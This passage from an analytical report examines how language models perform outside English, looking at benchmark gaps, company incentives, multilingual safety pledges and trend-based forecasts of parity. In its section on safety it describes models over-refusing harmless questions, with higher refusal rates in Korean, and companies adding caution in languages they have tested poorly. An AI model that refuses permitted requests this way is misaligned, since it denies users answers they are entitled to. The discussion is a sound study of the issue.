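The smallest and largest models in the table have almost the same gap in points between English and other languages. But the smallest is hardly better than guessing outside English, while the largest has more than half of its English ability. On the MMLU exam, the gap grew from 4.9 to 7.6 points, even though the above-chance score outside English rose from 21 to 60 percent of the above-chance score in English.

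Part of the improvement on StoryCloze comes from a ceiling effect, in which the gap shrinks as English scores approach the maximum. After correcting for guessing, the odds of a correct answer in the other languages rose from 0.12 to 0.26 times the odds in English as the model grew 144-fold. The handicap roughly halved, so scaling helps, but closing the gap this way takes very large increases in model size.

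The choice of training text was again at least as important. Google's Gemma 3 27B is less than half the size of Qwen2.5-72B, but its above-chance score on StoryCloze was 77 percent of its English score. Across all the tests, however, it averaged 56 percent in Croatian and 49 percent in Telugu, although both languages have between 2 and 3 billion tokens in the 2024 count. Training on other Slavic languages can help a model with Croatian, and a Croatian token probably holds more text than a Telugu one.

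Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested grammar instead in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*. For each of 101 languages, they gave models pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "the system acts" and "the system act". A model passed if it assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence. The test covers only agreement between verbs and their subjects, and guessing would score 50 percent.

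They also measured how much of this knowledge a model lost in post-training, as a share of its score above 50. The table groups languages by their number of tokens in Common Crawl. All figures are percentages, and the first two columns of scores are for models before post-training.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Loss in post-training, Gemma 3 1B | Loss in post-training, Gemma 3 27B |
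|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 100 billion | 98.6 | 98.9 | 23.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 96.8 | 97.8 | 33.6 | 9.3 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 86.6 | 88.2 | 36.9 | 16.1 |
| 10 million or less | 66.7 | 68.6 | 35.9 | 20.6 |

Chen and Jumelet emphasise that larger models reduce the loss unevenly, and that languages with little text keep the highest losses. This is a problem for languages in the last two rows. But languages with 1 to 100 billion tokens do nearly as well as those with more than 100 billion, both before and after post-training. By the counts above, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu are in this group. Gujarati is in the row below, although it has tens of millions of speakers.

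Size isn't the main cause of the loss in post-training either. Among the largest models of six families, the average loss ranged from 1.4 percent for TinyAya, which has only 3.35 billion parameters, to 30.9 percent for Gemma 4 31B. Developers don't disclose enough about their methods to explain the difference, but the difference suggests that changing the method could recover much of the loss without new text.

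### Which abilities have to wait for more text

The grammar test suggests that basic grammar and comprehension need about a billion tokens. Most of the mid-resource languages already have that much, and Swahili is close. A model that understands the question can then use reasoning it learned in English. An improvement in mathematics or programming should therefore reach Bengali in the same release as English, with a small loss from misread questions. The open-weight results suggest that this loss will be largest in small models and when users turn reasoning off.

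General facts transfer across languages too, which fits the near-parity on exams. The recent gains in Yoruba show that even a language with very little text can catch up quickly on exam questions. So the shortage of text is a weak reason to expect a delay of more than a year or two in reasoning and general knowledge, at least in the largest models.

Natural writing is different, because a model can't learn from English how young people in Dhaka joke with each other, or which of two correct Tamil phrases sounds like a government form. The scaling argument probably holds here, since the missing text would contain exactly what the model lacks. Repeating the available text and improving the mixture of training text can help, but translated text may reinforce stiff phrasing. The useful material may also be in speech and private messages rather than on public web pages. Progress could easily take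 several years longer than on exams and will depend on whether someone collects that material.

A model's knowledge of local facts depends less on the language than on whether anyone has recorded them in text available to the model. Kenyan statutes are in English, so a model can learn them and explain them in Swahili. The customary rules for dividing a family's land may not be online in any language. A larger model or better transfer between languages won't help with facts like these, and there is no reason to expect this gap to close on the same schedule as the others.

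## What reasons do AI companies have to close the remaining gaps?

Models can't learn natural writing or local facts in a language until somebody collects the right text, so progress on both depends partly on what AI companies expect to gain. Companies have different reasons to improve capability and safety. Better Bengali writing attracts Bengali-speaking customers, whereas getting a model to refuse dangerous requests in Bengali mainly spares the company scandals and lawsuits, and the people this protects may not speak Bengali.

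### The pull of the Indian market

The commercial reason is easiest to see in India. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there in February 2026, which makes India its second-largest market. India is also Anthropic's second-largest market, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

User numbers are a poor guide to revenue, though. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Go plan in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees (under $5) a month, and in November it began giving new subscribers a free year. Many Indian customers also work in English. One of Anthropic's main Indian deals, described in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), brings Claude and its coding tool to telecoms and other regulated industries through the IT company Infosys. A company could sign many such deals without earning much from work in Hindi or Telugu.

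The prospect of gaining new customers is a better commercial reason to close the gaps than the risk of losing existing ones. OpenAI estimates that about a billion Indians don't use English as their primary language, roughly ten times its weekly users in the country. A company whose models are poor at Telugu may fail to attract the parents of Hyderabad's software workers, even though it won't lose the workers themselves.

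OpenAI cited the Indian market as a reason for building IndQA, a test of how well models understand and reason about Indian culture and everyday life. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages and ten cultural domains, and 261 experts helped create them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages*, the experts wrote questions from their own regions and fields, along with ideal answers and grading criteria. OpenAI then kept only the questions that most of the models it tried had failed.

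That selection leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, so IndQA should register improvements that a nearly saturated exam would miss. But it can't measure parity because the questions differ between languages, and OpenAI warns against using it to rank languages. A rising Telugu score would show that OpenAI's models are getting better at Telugu questions, but not how their performance in Telugu compares with their performance in English.

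A test like this is cheap for a large company. If each expert cost $5,000 (an invented figure), the total would be $1.3 million, or about $109,000 per language and 1.3 cents per weekly user in India. The cost of improving a language is also largely fixed, so low revenue per user matters much less when there are 100 million users than in a language with one million.

Around August 2025, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to collect better and more representative training text in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. It says its models improved as a result and that it is still working on their fluency. It is also working with the Indian data organisation Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project to build tests of practical tasks in farming and law.

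Most speakers of Bengali and Urdu live in Bangladesh and Pakistan, but they benefit from work that companies do for the Indian market. No comparable market drives work on Yoruba or Javanese. A company can reach many educated Nigerians in English and most Javanese speakers in Indonesian, which weakens the commercial reason to improve its models in Yoruba or Javanese.

### Local rivals and open models

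Companies that neglect a language may lose customers to competitors that support it. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian developer Sarvam launched models with 30 and 105 billion parameters that cover 22 Indian languages. It also has partnerships with Qualcomm, Bosch and the phone maker HMD to run models on devices. Reliance, India's largest conglomerate, plans AI services in 22 languages. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, reports that a national programme chose 12 startups from more than 500 proposals to develop models trained on Indian data.

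Regional developers can build on existing models. Sailor2, which did so well in Javanese, was adapted from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION team, which develops a family of models for Southeast Asia, has also built on Qwen. The Canadian company Cohere offers open-weight models that cover more than 70 languages and can run on local devices.

These rivals can win a customer-service contract in Telugu with a cheap model that handles the language well, even if it can't match the best American model at mathematics. Competition should therefore put the most pressure on companies to improve their small, cheap models, which also have the largest remaining gaps.

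But some demand for local models has little to do with language. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argued at the summit that governments and hospitals need to control the switch that turns their AI on and off. Better Hindi in OpenAI's models wouldn't meet that need. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, proposed that countries build their own capabilities on top of American technology. If they do, local firms may do much of the language work, which would give the frontier companies less reason to do it themselves.

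The summit's investment figures are poor evidence on this question. India's technology minister expects over $200 billion in AI and related investment within two years, but much of what companies announced was for data centres, which can serve English speakers just as easily as Tamil speakers.

### Safety pays off differently

AI companies have a reason to make their models refuse the most dangerous requests even in languages that bring in no money. Anyone with a translation tool can ask for help with a weapon in Javanese, and the victims could be anywhere. If the model helped, the company would face the same outrage as if the request had been in English.

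Everyday harms are more local. When a model's advice leads a Swahili speaker to stop taking a medicine, the person harmed is probably in East Africa, and so are the journalists, courts and regulators most likely to respond. A company with few customers and no office there has less to fear from them.

Over-refusal is a particular risk in such markets. A company worried about scandals can make a model more cautious in a language it hasn't tested well, and the users who are refused harmless answers have little influence over the company. The higher refusal rates for harmless questions in Korean are compatible with this, although nobody has shown that a company chose them.

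Legal duties generally apply in every language. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, with no exception for requests in languages such as Swahili. But regulators have said little about which languages to test, so a company could easily conclude that English tests are enough. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) found no explicit or prominent mention of safety across languages in the process of drafting the Act's code of practice or in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed.

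### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments partly filled that gap on 19 February 2026. They are two voluntary pledges, one on publishing data about how people use AI and the other on "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". Under the second, companies will work with governments and local partners on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluation in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, the Indian newspaper Lokmat Times reported. The companies keep flexibility in which tools and evaluation methods they use.

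The pledge's stated aim, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), is to make AI systems effective across languages, cultures and real uses, which is mostly about capability. A company could honour this wording by testing how well its model advises Telugu-speaking farmers, without checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Telugu. The pledge also lets companies decide which languages to test and what score is good enough.

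The Asia Group lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere as signatories of the New Delhi frontier AI pact, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* gives the same list without Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. Mistral Large 3 had one of the largest safety gaps on MultiJail in 2026, and Grok had high unsafe rates in every language, so the pact doesn't cover some of the companies whose models need the most improvement.

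Reporting is voluntary as well. The Asia Group expects companies to publish their usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and to report progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), which the OECD was revising in March. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions investment in languages that are poorly represented in typical training data, but a Telugu speaker would learn more from a test result than from a statement about effort.

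The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the pledge a massive step forward but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent tests, and they want companies to publish the results of their own tests regularly. Publication would probably strengthen incentives the most, because a company that has to publish its Yoruba score next to its English one has a reason to improve the Yoruba score.

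### What safety testing costs

Safety tests on weapons and cyberattacks cost more than ordinary language tests because few people have both the native fluency and the technical expertise to write and grade them. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends checking automated graders separately in each language, rather than validating a grader in English and reusing it in 40 others.

The Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers. A few would get full testing, more would get basic testing, and the rest would get a minimum level of safety. Companies would choose the top tier partly by number of speakers and partly by where attackers are likely to be. The Forum wants coverage of attempts to get around safeguards to include more languages. The plan is sensible, but it would give companies a defensible reason to leave Yoruba out of the top tier for years.

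Money can't solve every problem. Cohere's research lab recruited 35 volunteers for the Burmese group of its Aya project, but their work stopped suddenly when civil war broke out. Power cuts and bad internet connections interrupted meetings with volunteers elsewhere.

### The case that incentives are too weak

Most of the money in AI probably comes from businesses and subscribers who work in English or in the languages of other rich countries. An engineer who makes the model slightly better at programming tasks in English may therefore earn the company more than one who fixes its mistakes with Tamil idioms. Even if the Tamil work would pay for itself, it competes with the English work for the same engineers and computers.

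Customers also rarely see how well a model works in their own language. The benchmark tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, cover computer use, coding, science, cybersecurity and several other areas, but not languages. OpenAI also published the announcement in Hindi, but left much of the text about cybersecurity safeguards and monitoring in English. The translation may just have been unfinished, but OpenAI evidently didn't consider a complete Hindi version essential at launch.

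Companies that publish multilingual scores as averages get little credit for improving one language. In an average over 42 languages, a ten-point gain in Yoruba adds only 0.24 points. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on a single aggregate score for safety, and the same advice would make sense for capability.

Poorer users are also less likely to get the best model, and parity in an expensive model does little for people who can't afford it. At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra on its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, but not on the free plan or ChatGPT Go. Anthropic's cheap Haiku 5.5 is still far behind Fable 5.2 in Yoruba.

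Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT needed many more tokens for the same text in several non-Latin scripts, which made it slower and more expensive to use. Their data are from 2023, and newer tokenizers usually split Hindi into fewer pieces. The extra cost today depends on the model.

A developer who runs an advice service on GPT-6 Astra pays $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If an English question with its instructions takes 1,000 tokens and the answer takes 500, the question costs 1 cent and the answer 2.5 cents. The table compares this with the cost in Hindi, assuming either a modern tokenizer that needs 1.5 times as many tokens as in English or an old one that needs 4.5 times as many. The second row adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The model writes these in English whatever the language of the question, and the developer pays for them as output.

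| Cost per exchange, in cents | English | Hindi, 1.5 times the tokens | Hindi, 4.5 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 3.5 | 5.25 | 15.75 |
| With English reasoning | 13.5 | 15.25 | 25.75 |

Without reasoning, a million exchanges would cost $35,000 in English and between $52,500 and $157,500 in Hindi. With reasoning, the Hindi surcharge stays the same in dollars but falls to 13 percent of the English price under the first assumption and 91 percent under the second.

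A company's incentive to reduce this cost depends on who pays it. A developer who pays by the token pays OpenAI more for a Hindi conversation than for an English one. On a free or flat-rate plan, OpenAI pays for the extra computing itself. Because OpenAI gives away subscriptions in India, it has a direct reason to use a tokenizer that encodes Hindi in fewer tokens, although it could also save money by offering a smaller model or fewer messages.

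In May 2025, Peppin and colleagues described how weak incentives could reinforce themselves. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and use models to grade the results. Both methods work best in languages that models already know well, so the gap could widen. Peppin and colleagues work for Cohere, which sells multilingual models and has an interest in the subject, but the mechanism is plausible. However, the best models' gap on exams has shrunk dramatically since May 2025.

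### The case that incentives hardly matter

The opposing view is that companies will close most of the gaps without working on them specifically. They have strong incentives to improve their models' reasoning for English-speaking customers, and much of that improvement reaches Bengali through cross-lingual transfer. On this view, a company's interest in Nigeria has little effect on how soon its model does well in Yoruba.

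Anthropic's work on ten Indian languages, including Hindi and Bengali, allows a rough test of whether targeted data is the main cause of progress. If it is, Hindi and Bengali should have closed more of their gap than Swahili and Yoruba, which the work didn't cover. The table shows the gap (100 minus the relative score) on Anthropic's exam results in late 2025 and November 2026. The large models are Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.2, and the small ones are Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5.

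| Language | Among the ten | Gap, large models | Share closed | Gap, small models | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | yes | 3.3 → 0.6 | 82% | 7.6 → 3.4 | 55% |
| Bengali | yes | 4.6 → 0.8 | 83% | 9.6 → 4.6 | 52% |
| Swahili | no | 8.9 → 0.8 | 91% | 21.7 → 6.0 | 72% |
| Yoruba | no | 20.3 → 1.5 | 93% | 47.3 → 13.0 | 73% |

The African languages closed a larger share of their gap in both model sizes, which is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on market size.

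The comparison has several weaknesses. Hindi and Bengali began closer to English, and translation errors may make the last point or two of the gap impossible to close. The switch to corrected translations in 2026 could have helped some languages more than others. Anthropic may have collected African text without announcing it. Its Indian data may have improved Claude's writing, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure.

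A similar argument applies to safety. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers do little safety training in Bengali. If so, the best models reached parity in Bengali on plain harmful requests without much deliberate effort, though filters may have helped.

General progress probably explains most of the gains on exams and in reasoning, at least in the largest models. It explains much less where transfer from English doesn't help, as with informal Tamil or unwritten local rules. Small models fall in between, because their developers have to divide limited capacity among languages, and markets can influence how they divide it.

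### Evidence that would separate the two views

Marathi and Nepali would make a good comparison because they are related, share a script and have tens of millions of speakers each, but only Marathi is among Anthropic's ten languages. Suppose Claude's gap fell from 6 points to 2 in Marathi and from 6 to 4 in Nepali, while another company that had targeted neither language cut both gaps from 6 to 4. The extra 2 points in Marathi would be a reasonable estimate of what Anthropic's effort achieved. If Claude's gap fell equally in both languages, the effort probably made little difference to what the test measured.

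Companies also have an incentive to look good on benchmarks, so the choice of test matters. OpenAI and Anthropic report scores on MMMLU, a translated exam that includes Swahili and Yoruba, so they may have worked on those languages to raise their scores. Javanese is in neither MMMLU nor Global-MMLU. If Javanese improved on an unpublished test as quickly as languages in those exams that have similar amounts of text, the wish for a good score couldn't be the main reason for its improvement.

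Tests of writing would be even more informative. If general progress is enough to close the gap, the best models from every company should improve at informal Tamil at about the same time. If incentives matter, the improvement should come first at companies that have paid for Tamil text or hired Tamil writers. Native speakers would have to judge the writing without knowing which model produced it.

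To test whether the New Delhi commitments improve safety, researchers could compare companies that signed them with those that didn't. Several signatories' models already had small gaps in 2026, so comparing only 2027 scores would make the pledge look more effective than it was. A fairer test would measure whether the signatories' remaining weaknesses, such as being easy to trick in Swahili, shrink faster after February 2026 than the same weaknesses in models from xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers.

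## How well have past forecasts and simple trend lines done?

Few people have put a date on parity in Bengali or Swahili. Most dated forecasts concern machine translation between widely used languages, and the best-known statements about languages with less text are undated warnings. Trend lines fitted to benchmark scores give numbers that can be checked. A line drawn in August 2025 would have forecast Claude's November 2026 exam gaps in Hindi and Bengali almost exactly, but it would have put near-parity in Swahili about three years too late.

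### Dated forecasts about translation

The clearest early forecast comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in May and June 2016. It asked 42 of its 352 respondents when AI would translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person. The question covered most types of text and "most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The median answer was eight years, or 2024.

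The survey's forecast was probably about right. When Han and colleagues had people rate translations of exam questions, those by GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored nearly as high as those by professional translators. But exam questions are only one type of text, and the survey's wording is unclear about whether Bengali counts as a popular language.

The survey's score depends heavily on which milestones are judged to have been met. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) checked 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that AI had not yet met the translation milestone. It used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The surveyed researchers scored 0.21. They would have done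 worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.29).

A commenter on the post counted the translation milestone as already met, based on a few quick tests of ChatGPT. The post had put the researchers' forecast for this milestone at 10 percent, which adds 0.01 to the total if AI had not met it and 0.81 if it had. With 32 milestones, that one disagreement changes the average by 0.025, about half the difference between the actual forecasts and the slower ones.

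*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave the same milestone at least an even chance within ten years. The survey also found that the form of a question can matter more than its content. Researchers who named a year for each probability put an even chance of AI outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave a probability for each year. Forecasts of parity in Swahili could also depend on how the survey question is framed.

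Forecasting platforms have a mixed record. Metaculus' *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"* (2017) asked when machine translation would match professional translators on an automatic measure. The median forecast was January 2021, with the middle half between August 2019 and August 2023. The question resolved in October 2018, before that range began.

The Metaculus crowd expected slower progress than occurred, but it was forecasting BLEU scores, which don't really measure parity. BLEU compares a translation's wording with that of a human reference. According to Metaculus' *When will machine translation achieve a word accuracy score*, the best English–French system of 2017 scored 40.56, and a score of 50 was comparable to professional work. A good translation can use different words from the reference, so a BLEU threshold is a poor test of whether a machine translates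 as well as a person.

The crowd did better on English exam scores. The median forecast for the best MMLU score in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6 percent, and the actual figure was 86.4 percent. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Will large language models become the state of the art* (2023) gave a 98 percent chance that language models would lead machine translation that year, and the models did. That question was fairly easy because it opened only in September.

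None of these questions names a mid-resource language. A later prediction market, *By 2028, can AI perform translation as good as a human*, uses the same standard as the 2016 survey, an untrained bilingual, and gives AI a 94 percent chance of meeting it. If AI met that standard in 2024, the market's question has already been settled.

### Microsoft's early claim of parity

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating a set of news articles from Chinese to English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of machine and human translations. The researchers said the result might not extend to other language pairs, especially those with little data.

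Läubli, Castilho and colleagues retested the same translations in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They used only articles originally written in Chinese, because half of the earlier test had been translated into Chinese from English, and translated texts tend to be simpler. Professional translators chose the more accurate of two versions without knowing which was the machine's. The figures are percentages of their choices.

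| What the translators saw | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5 | 9.1 | 41.4 |
| Whole articles | 37.0 | 11.0 | 52.0 |

The difference is significant only for whole articles. Some errors are hard to notice in a single sentence. In one article, the machine translated the same event's name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

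The result also depended on who rated the translations. In a separate comparison, two professional translators rated the human version significantly higher than Microsoft's, but three language-technology researchers who were native Chinese speakers did not.

The 2018 claim was premature, even for two languages with enormous amounts of text. It also depended on defining parity as a failure to find a difference. Excluding ties, translators rating single sentences preferred the human version 45.5 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points, which is compatible with a small preference for either side. A claim of parity in Bengali writing would need experts in Bengali to rate whole documents, with a sample large enough to detect a difference that matters.

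### Warnings without dates

Joshi and colleagues, often cited for warning that technology was leaving most languages behind, were more hopeful about languages with more data. They thought it "probably impossible" to lift the 2,191 languages with almost no data, but expected promising tools for the group that includes Swahili and Yoruba "a few years down the line". They thought Bengali's group could be "very well off" if it continued to benefit from pretraining.

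Both hopeful statements have turned out right, as far as such loosely worded statements can. Joshi and colleagues also identified the main cause, pretraining on unlabelled text, which they expected to reduce the need for labelled datasets. They were probably too pessimistic about Telugu's group, which they thought would need an organised movement to collect labelled data. Strong models now do about as well in Telugu as in Bengali on translated exams, and much of that progress seems to come from general improvements in the models.

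In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) reported that progress in the field had reached only a "minuscule subset" of languages. They found that the wealth of a language's users predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of users did. They also argued that extending progress from one language to another is costly and far from automatic.

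They described the present and didn't forecast when it would change. Their account would still have been a misleading guide to exam performance over the next five years. Between late 2025 and November 2026, Claude closed a larger share of its gap in Swahili and Yoruba than in Hindi and Bengali, though Anthropic had announced no special work on the two African languages. Papers are also a less useful measure now that a few companies' general models handle most language tasks.

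Blasi and colleagues did offer a way to make such warnings testable. Their measure of how well technology serves the world is

M = Σ dₗ × uₗ, with dₗ = nₗ^τ / Σ nₗ^τ

Here *u*ₗ is performance in a language as a share of the best achievable, and *n*ₗ is its number of speakers. Setting τ = 1 weights languages by their number of speakers, and τ = 0 weights them equally. If Claude's relative exam scores stand in for *u*, the average gap across Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba fell from 13.4 to 0.7 points between October 2024 and November 2026 when weighted by speakers, and from 19.0 to 0.9 when weighted equally. A warning that used this measure and gave a date would have been easy to score.

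Peppin and colleagues warned that the language gap "risks widening and deepening if not addressed", but gave no date or measure. Later progress on exams doesn't make the warning wrong, because some companies did address the gap. The warning also covers thousands of smaller languages, where the gap may well have widened.

Company plans are equally hard to score. Google's 2022 plan to support 1,000 languages and Meta's No Language Left Behind project of the same year both aimed to cover more languages, but a model can cover Yoruba and still perform far worse in it than in English.

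| Statement | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI translates like an untrained bilingual by 2024 (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | about right |
| Machine translation matches professionals on BLEU by January 2021 (Metaculus) | 2017 | too slow by 27 months |
| Parity in Chinese–English news translation (Hassan and colleagues) | 2018 | wrong at the time |
| Promising tools for Swahili in a few years (Joshi and colleagues) | 2020 | right, but loosely worded |
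| Bengali could do very well through pretraining (Joshi and colleagues) | 2020 | right, but conditional |
| Transfer between languages is costly and not automatic (Blasi and colleagues) | 2021 | not a forecast |
| The gap may widen if nobody addresses it (Peppin and colleagues) | 2025 | too vague to score |

With so few scoreable statements, the table can't establish whether forecasters are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about languages.

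### Fitting a halving time

The simplest useful trend model assumes that a gap shrinks by the same proportion every month:

gap(t) = gap(0) × 0.5^(t/h)

Here *t* is the number of months since the first measurement and *h* is the halving time. Two measurements are enough to find it:

h = t × ln 2 / ln(gap(0) / gap(t))

Claude's Hindi gap (100 minus its relative score) fell from 10.7 in October 2024 to 3.2 ten months later. The halving time is therefore 10 × 0.693 / ln(10.7/3.2), or 5.7 months.

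The main alternative is a logistic curve, which falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again:

gap(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(k(t − m)))

The constant *k* sets how fast the gap closes, and *m* is the month when the gap is 50. Under this model, the ratio gap / (100 − gap) shrinks by the same proportion every month. The two curves are almost identical for small gaps, so the choice between them matters mainly for a language that starts far behind.

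Neither curve ever reaches zero. A forecast of parity therefore needs a threshold, such as a gap of one point.

### What the trend predicted for November 2026

The backtest below uses only what a forecaster could have known in August 2025. The starting scores are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and the August scores are for Claude Opus 4.1, both from Anthropic. The forecast extends the exponential curve by 15 months, and the last column gives the gap that Anthropic then reported for Claude Fable 5.2.

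| Language | October 2024 | August 2025 | Halving time in months | Forecast for November 2026 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 10.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bengali | 14.1 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Swahili | 16.1 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Yoruba | 35.1 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 8.3 | 1.5 |

The forecasts for Hindi and Bengali were off by 0.1 points. For Swahili and Yoruba, the predicted gaps were more than five times too large. The curve projected that Swahili's gap would fall below one point in November 2029, but Claude reached that level by November 2026.

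The trend's success in Hindi and Bengali is only weak evidence that it forecasts well. The trend did beat the assumption that nothing would change, but Hindi's gap was already down to 3.2 points, so any halving time between four and eight months would have given a forecast between 0.2 and 0.9 points.

Other ways of drawing the trend line give different forecasts of the gaps in November 2026, as the next table shows. A negative gap means a better score than in English.

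| Method | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Logistic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Straight line | −8.1 | −10.4 | 1.4 | −3.4 |
| Exponential, from February 2025 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| Actual gap | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The logistic curve hardly helps. The straight line comes closest for Swahili and Yoruba, but only by luck, since the same method predicts a Claude score ten points higher in Bengali than in English.

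The starting point matters more than the choice between the two curves. Yoruba's gap fell by almost 12 points in the first four months and by less than 4 in the next six. A smooth curve through the first and last measurements misses this slowdown and puts the February 2025 gap at 27.9 points, when it was actually 23.3. Progress came in jumps between generations of models, so a forecaster who measured during a pause would have expected the pause to continue.

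Over the full 25 months, the halving times were very similar, at 6.0 months in Hindi and Bengali, 5.8 in Swahili and 5.5 in Yoruba. This suggests that in August 2025 it would have been better to assume that languages with less text would eventually follow the pace of Hindi and Bengali. Applying a halving time of 5.8 months from August gives 1.7 points for Swahili and 3.3 for Yoruba, which are still too high but much closer than the results from their own trends. However, this assumption was chosen with hindsight, and nobody has tested it on other languages.

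### How much the changes in the test matter

Opus 4.1 took the exam with extended thinking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did not, so part of the early improvement was probably a one-off gain. The fourth row of the table above removes that change by starting the trend in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already used extended thinking. The forecasts for Hindi and Bengali remain close, but those for Swahili and Yoruba get worse. The switch to extended thinking therefore can't explain why the trend was too slow for Swahili and Yoruba, and if anything it made the trend look faster.

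The later switch to Global-MMLU is a bigger problem. Anthropic was still publishing scores on the old test in July 2026. Testing Sonnet 4.5 on Global-MMLU would show how much the switch contributed.

For now, Spanish gives a rough idea of how much the new test may have lowered the gaps. Claude's Spanish gap fell from 1.9 to 0.2 points between August 2025 and November 2026. If the new test caused that entire 1.7-point fall and lowered every other gap by the same amount, Fable 5.2's gaps on the old test would have been about 2.3 points in Hindi, 2.5 in Bengali and Swahili, and 3.2 in Yoruba. The Hindi and Bengali forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 would then have been far too optimistic, and the Swahili and Yoruba forecasts would still have been too pessimistic.

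The Swahili forecast was right only if the new test accounts for 4.3 points, and the Yoruba forecast only if it accounts for 6.8. Bad translations could be more common in those languages than in Spanish, but an effect that large is unlikely because Claude Haiku 5.5 still has large gaps on the new test. The evidence that the forecasts were wrong for Swahili and Yoruba is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were right for Hindi and Bengali.

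### One company's series is thin evidence

The four languages are closer to one test of the method than four, because every score comes from the same three models, and a single change in Anthropic's training data or methods could have moved the scores in all four. An exponential curve also has two unknowns, the starting gap and the halving time, so it fits any two measurements exactly and leaves no error from which to estimate how wrong the forecast might be.

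Anthropic's small models provide a second check. The table's forecast for Haiku 5.5 is based on Haiku 3.5 and 4.5. It assumes the three models are each a year apart, which is roughly right.

| Language | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Forecast for Haiku 5.5 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 19.9 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 27.1 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Swahili | 35.3 | 21.7 | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| Yoruba | 53.9 | 47.3 | 41.5 | 13.0 |

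As with the large models, the trend line for the small models predicted slightly faster progress than occurred in Hindi and Bengali, and much slower progress than occurred in Swahili and Yoruba. But the small models come from the same developer as the large ones, and the same changes in thinking and translation affected their scores, so they add less evidence than a series from another company would.

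OpenAI's early results suggest that trends are not this regular everywhere. On translated school science questions, the Yoruba gap halved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the Swahili gap widened slightly, probably by chance. A forecaster who extrapolated from those two Swahili scores would have predicted that the gap would keep widening.

### Why the trend doesn't carry over to harder tests

The exam's six-month halving time may not hold for other tasks, mainly because of ceiling compression, in which gaps between scores shrink as the scores approach the maximum.

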